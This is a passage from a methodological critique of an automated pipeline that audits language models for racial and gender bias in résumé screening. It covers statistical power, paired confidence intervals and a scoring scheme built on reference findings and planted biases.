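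The 20% is the top of the 5 to 20% range that Arcuschin and colleagues observed. With fewer discordant pairs there is less random variation, so the minimum detectable gap falls to 3.3 points at 10% and 2.3 points at 5%. The next table uses the discordant share that Gao and colleagues measured for each model. Its last two columns give the chance of detecting the racial gap with 1,600 pairs and the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance.

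| Model | Racial gap in the audit | Discordant pairs | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of detection | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01 | 15.2% | 4.0 | 42% | 2,900 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 5.8% | 2.5 | 59% | 2,200 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60 | 5.9% | 2.5 | 26% | 3,900 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 | 2.3% | 1.6 | 6% | 8,700 |

All four gaps were highly significant in the audit, which had 24,024 pairs for each model, but a pipeline that worked perfectly would find only 1.3 of them on average. Finding just one would therefore not suggest a fault. The racial gaps in the other ten models are all smaller than the pipeline could reliably detect for each model, so missing them would not suggest a fault either. Among the gender gaps, only Claude 3 Haiku's 5.8 points in favour of women would be reliably detectable.

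The pipeline may do worse than this because it ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 rather than zero, so more pairs would get different answers by chance. Setting the temperature to zero, or taking the majority answer from several runs, would probably lower the discordant share, though the second would require more model calls.

### When an interval seems to contradict the test

Arcuschin and colleagues calculated their published intervals without accounting for the pairing, which is why 17 of the 52 include zero. The invented example from the start shows how much difference accounting for the pairing makes. In its 1,000 pairs, the model accepted 64.0% of the A versions and 61.5% of the B versions. It accepted only the A version in 40 pairs and only the B version in 15 (*p* about 0.001).

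If the two sets of decisions came from 2,000 unrelated applicants, the standard error of the 2.5-point gap would be

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000 + 0.615 × 0.385 / 1,000) = 0.0216, or 2.16 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it would run from −1.7 to 6.7 points and include zero. The Agresti-Caffo method the paper uses adds one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection to each group before calculating the interval, which barely changes the result with 1,000 applications in each group.

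But the applicants are not unrelated. The A and B versions of a strong application will usually both succeed, and those of a weak one will usually both fail. Most of the variation in the calculation above comes from differences between strong and weak applications, which cancel out within each pair. The paired standard error uses only the pairs that split:

√(55 − (40 − 15)² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0074, or 0.74 points.

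The data and the gap are unchanged, but the interval now runs from 1.1 to 3.9 points. It excludes zero, in agreement with McNemar's test.

One of the pipeline's results has exactly this problem. Gemma 3 12B favoured résumés with African American names by 3.3 points, and the published interval runs from −0.2 to 6.8. To count as a finding, the gap needed a *p*-value below about 0.0006, which implies a paired interval no wider than roughly 1.4 to 5.2. (If four of the résumés come from each original, as seems likely, a correct interval would be somewhat wider than that.)

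### Keeping score

A fairer test would begin with a written record of each reference finding, giving the exact model version, the cue, the kind of output, the direction, and the gap with an interval that accounts for the pairing. For example, the record of one result from Gao and colleagues would state that Claude Haiku 4.5, with first and last names as the cue and a one-word decision on a phone interview as the output, favoured Black applicants by 0.70 points, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.94. The record should also include the prompt and the applications, since the audits of GPT-3.5 produced conflicting results when those changed.

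The next step is to repeat the manual audit on the model that the pipeline will examine, because companies update and retire their models and a finding from 2024 may no longer hold. If the gap appears again, the new result replaces the old figure. If a repeat with enough pairs shows no gap, the entry becomes a case where the pipeline should report no bias.

The pipeline then runs on the same model and applications, without seeing the record. Each entry with a bias gets one of four scores:

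- **Hit:** the pipeline reports a bias in the same direction.
- **Miss:** it tested the attribute on enough pairs to have an 80% chance of finding the gap, and did not report it.
- **Reversal:** it reports a bias in the opposite direction.
- **Untested:** it never proposed the attribute, rejected the rewritten pairs, dropped the attribute for citations before testing it, or had too few pairs.

Known biases that the pipeline never tested need a separate count. Counting them as misses would attribute earlier failures to the statistical test, but leaving them out would make a pipeline that tested very little look better than it is. It would also help to record the step at which each one was dropped, because a pipeline looking for unverbalised biases is right to drop an attribute that the model openly cites, and this shouldn't count against it.

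By these rules, five of the eight reference findings from Karvonen and Marks are hits and none are reversals. The other three can't be scored from the published tables, because some versions of the attribute are labelled "verbalised" and the others "not significant", which is ambiguous. All eight findings favour women or Black applicants, so a pipeline that tended to report such biases whatever the model did would have scored just as well.

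Reference cases with no bias would expose a pipeline like that. Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4-mini are a good candidate, since they rule out all but very small gaps in that test. The interval for the racial gap runs from 0.48 points in favour of Black applicants to 0.21 in favour of White ones. Vohra and Ravikiran used another kind of control. They took names from a single group and divided them into imaginary groups, so that any gap between those groups would be a false alarm.

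Planted biases can supply the directions and sizes that the audits lack. To control the size, a researcher could replace the language model with a simple screening program that adds a fixed bonus for one group, and adjust the bonus until the gap is 1 point, then 2, and so on. Such a program writes no chain of thought, so the citation check would need a separate test. With 1,600 pairs, 10% of them discordant, and a threshold of 0.001, the statistics alone predict these detection rates:

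| Planted gap | Expected detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.1% |
| 1 point | 2% |
| 2 points | 22% |
| 3 points | 69% |
| 4 points | 96% |

If the pipeline found only half of the 4-point gaps, the sample size could not explain the misses, so its builders would need to check how it proposes attributes and rewrites applications.
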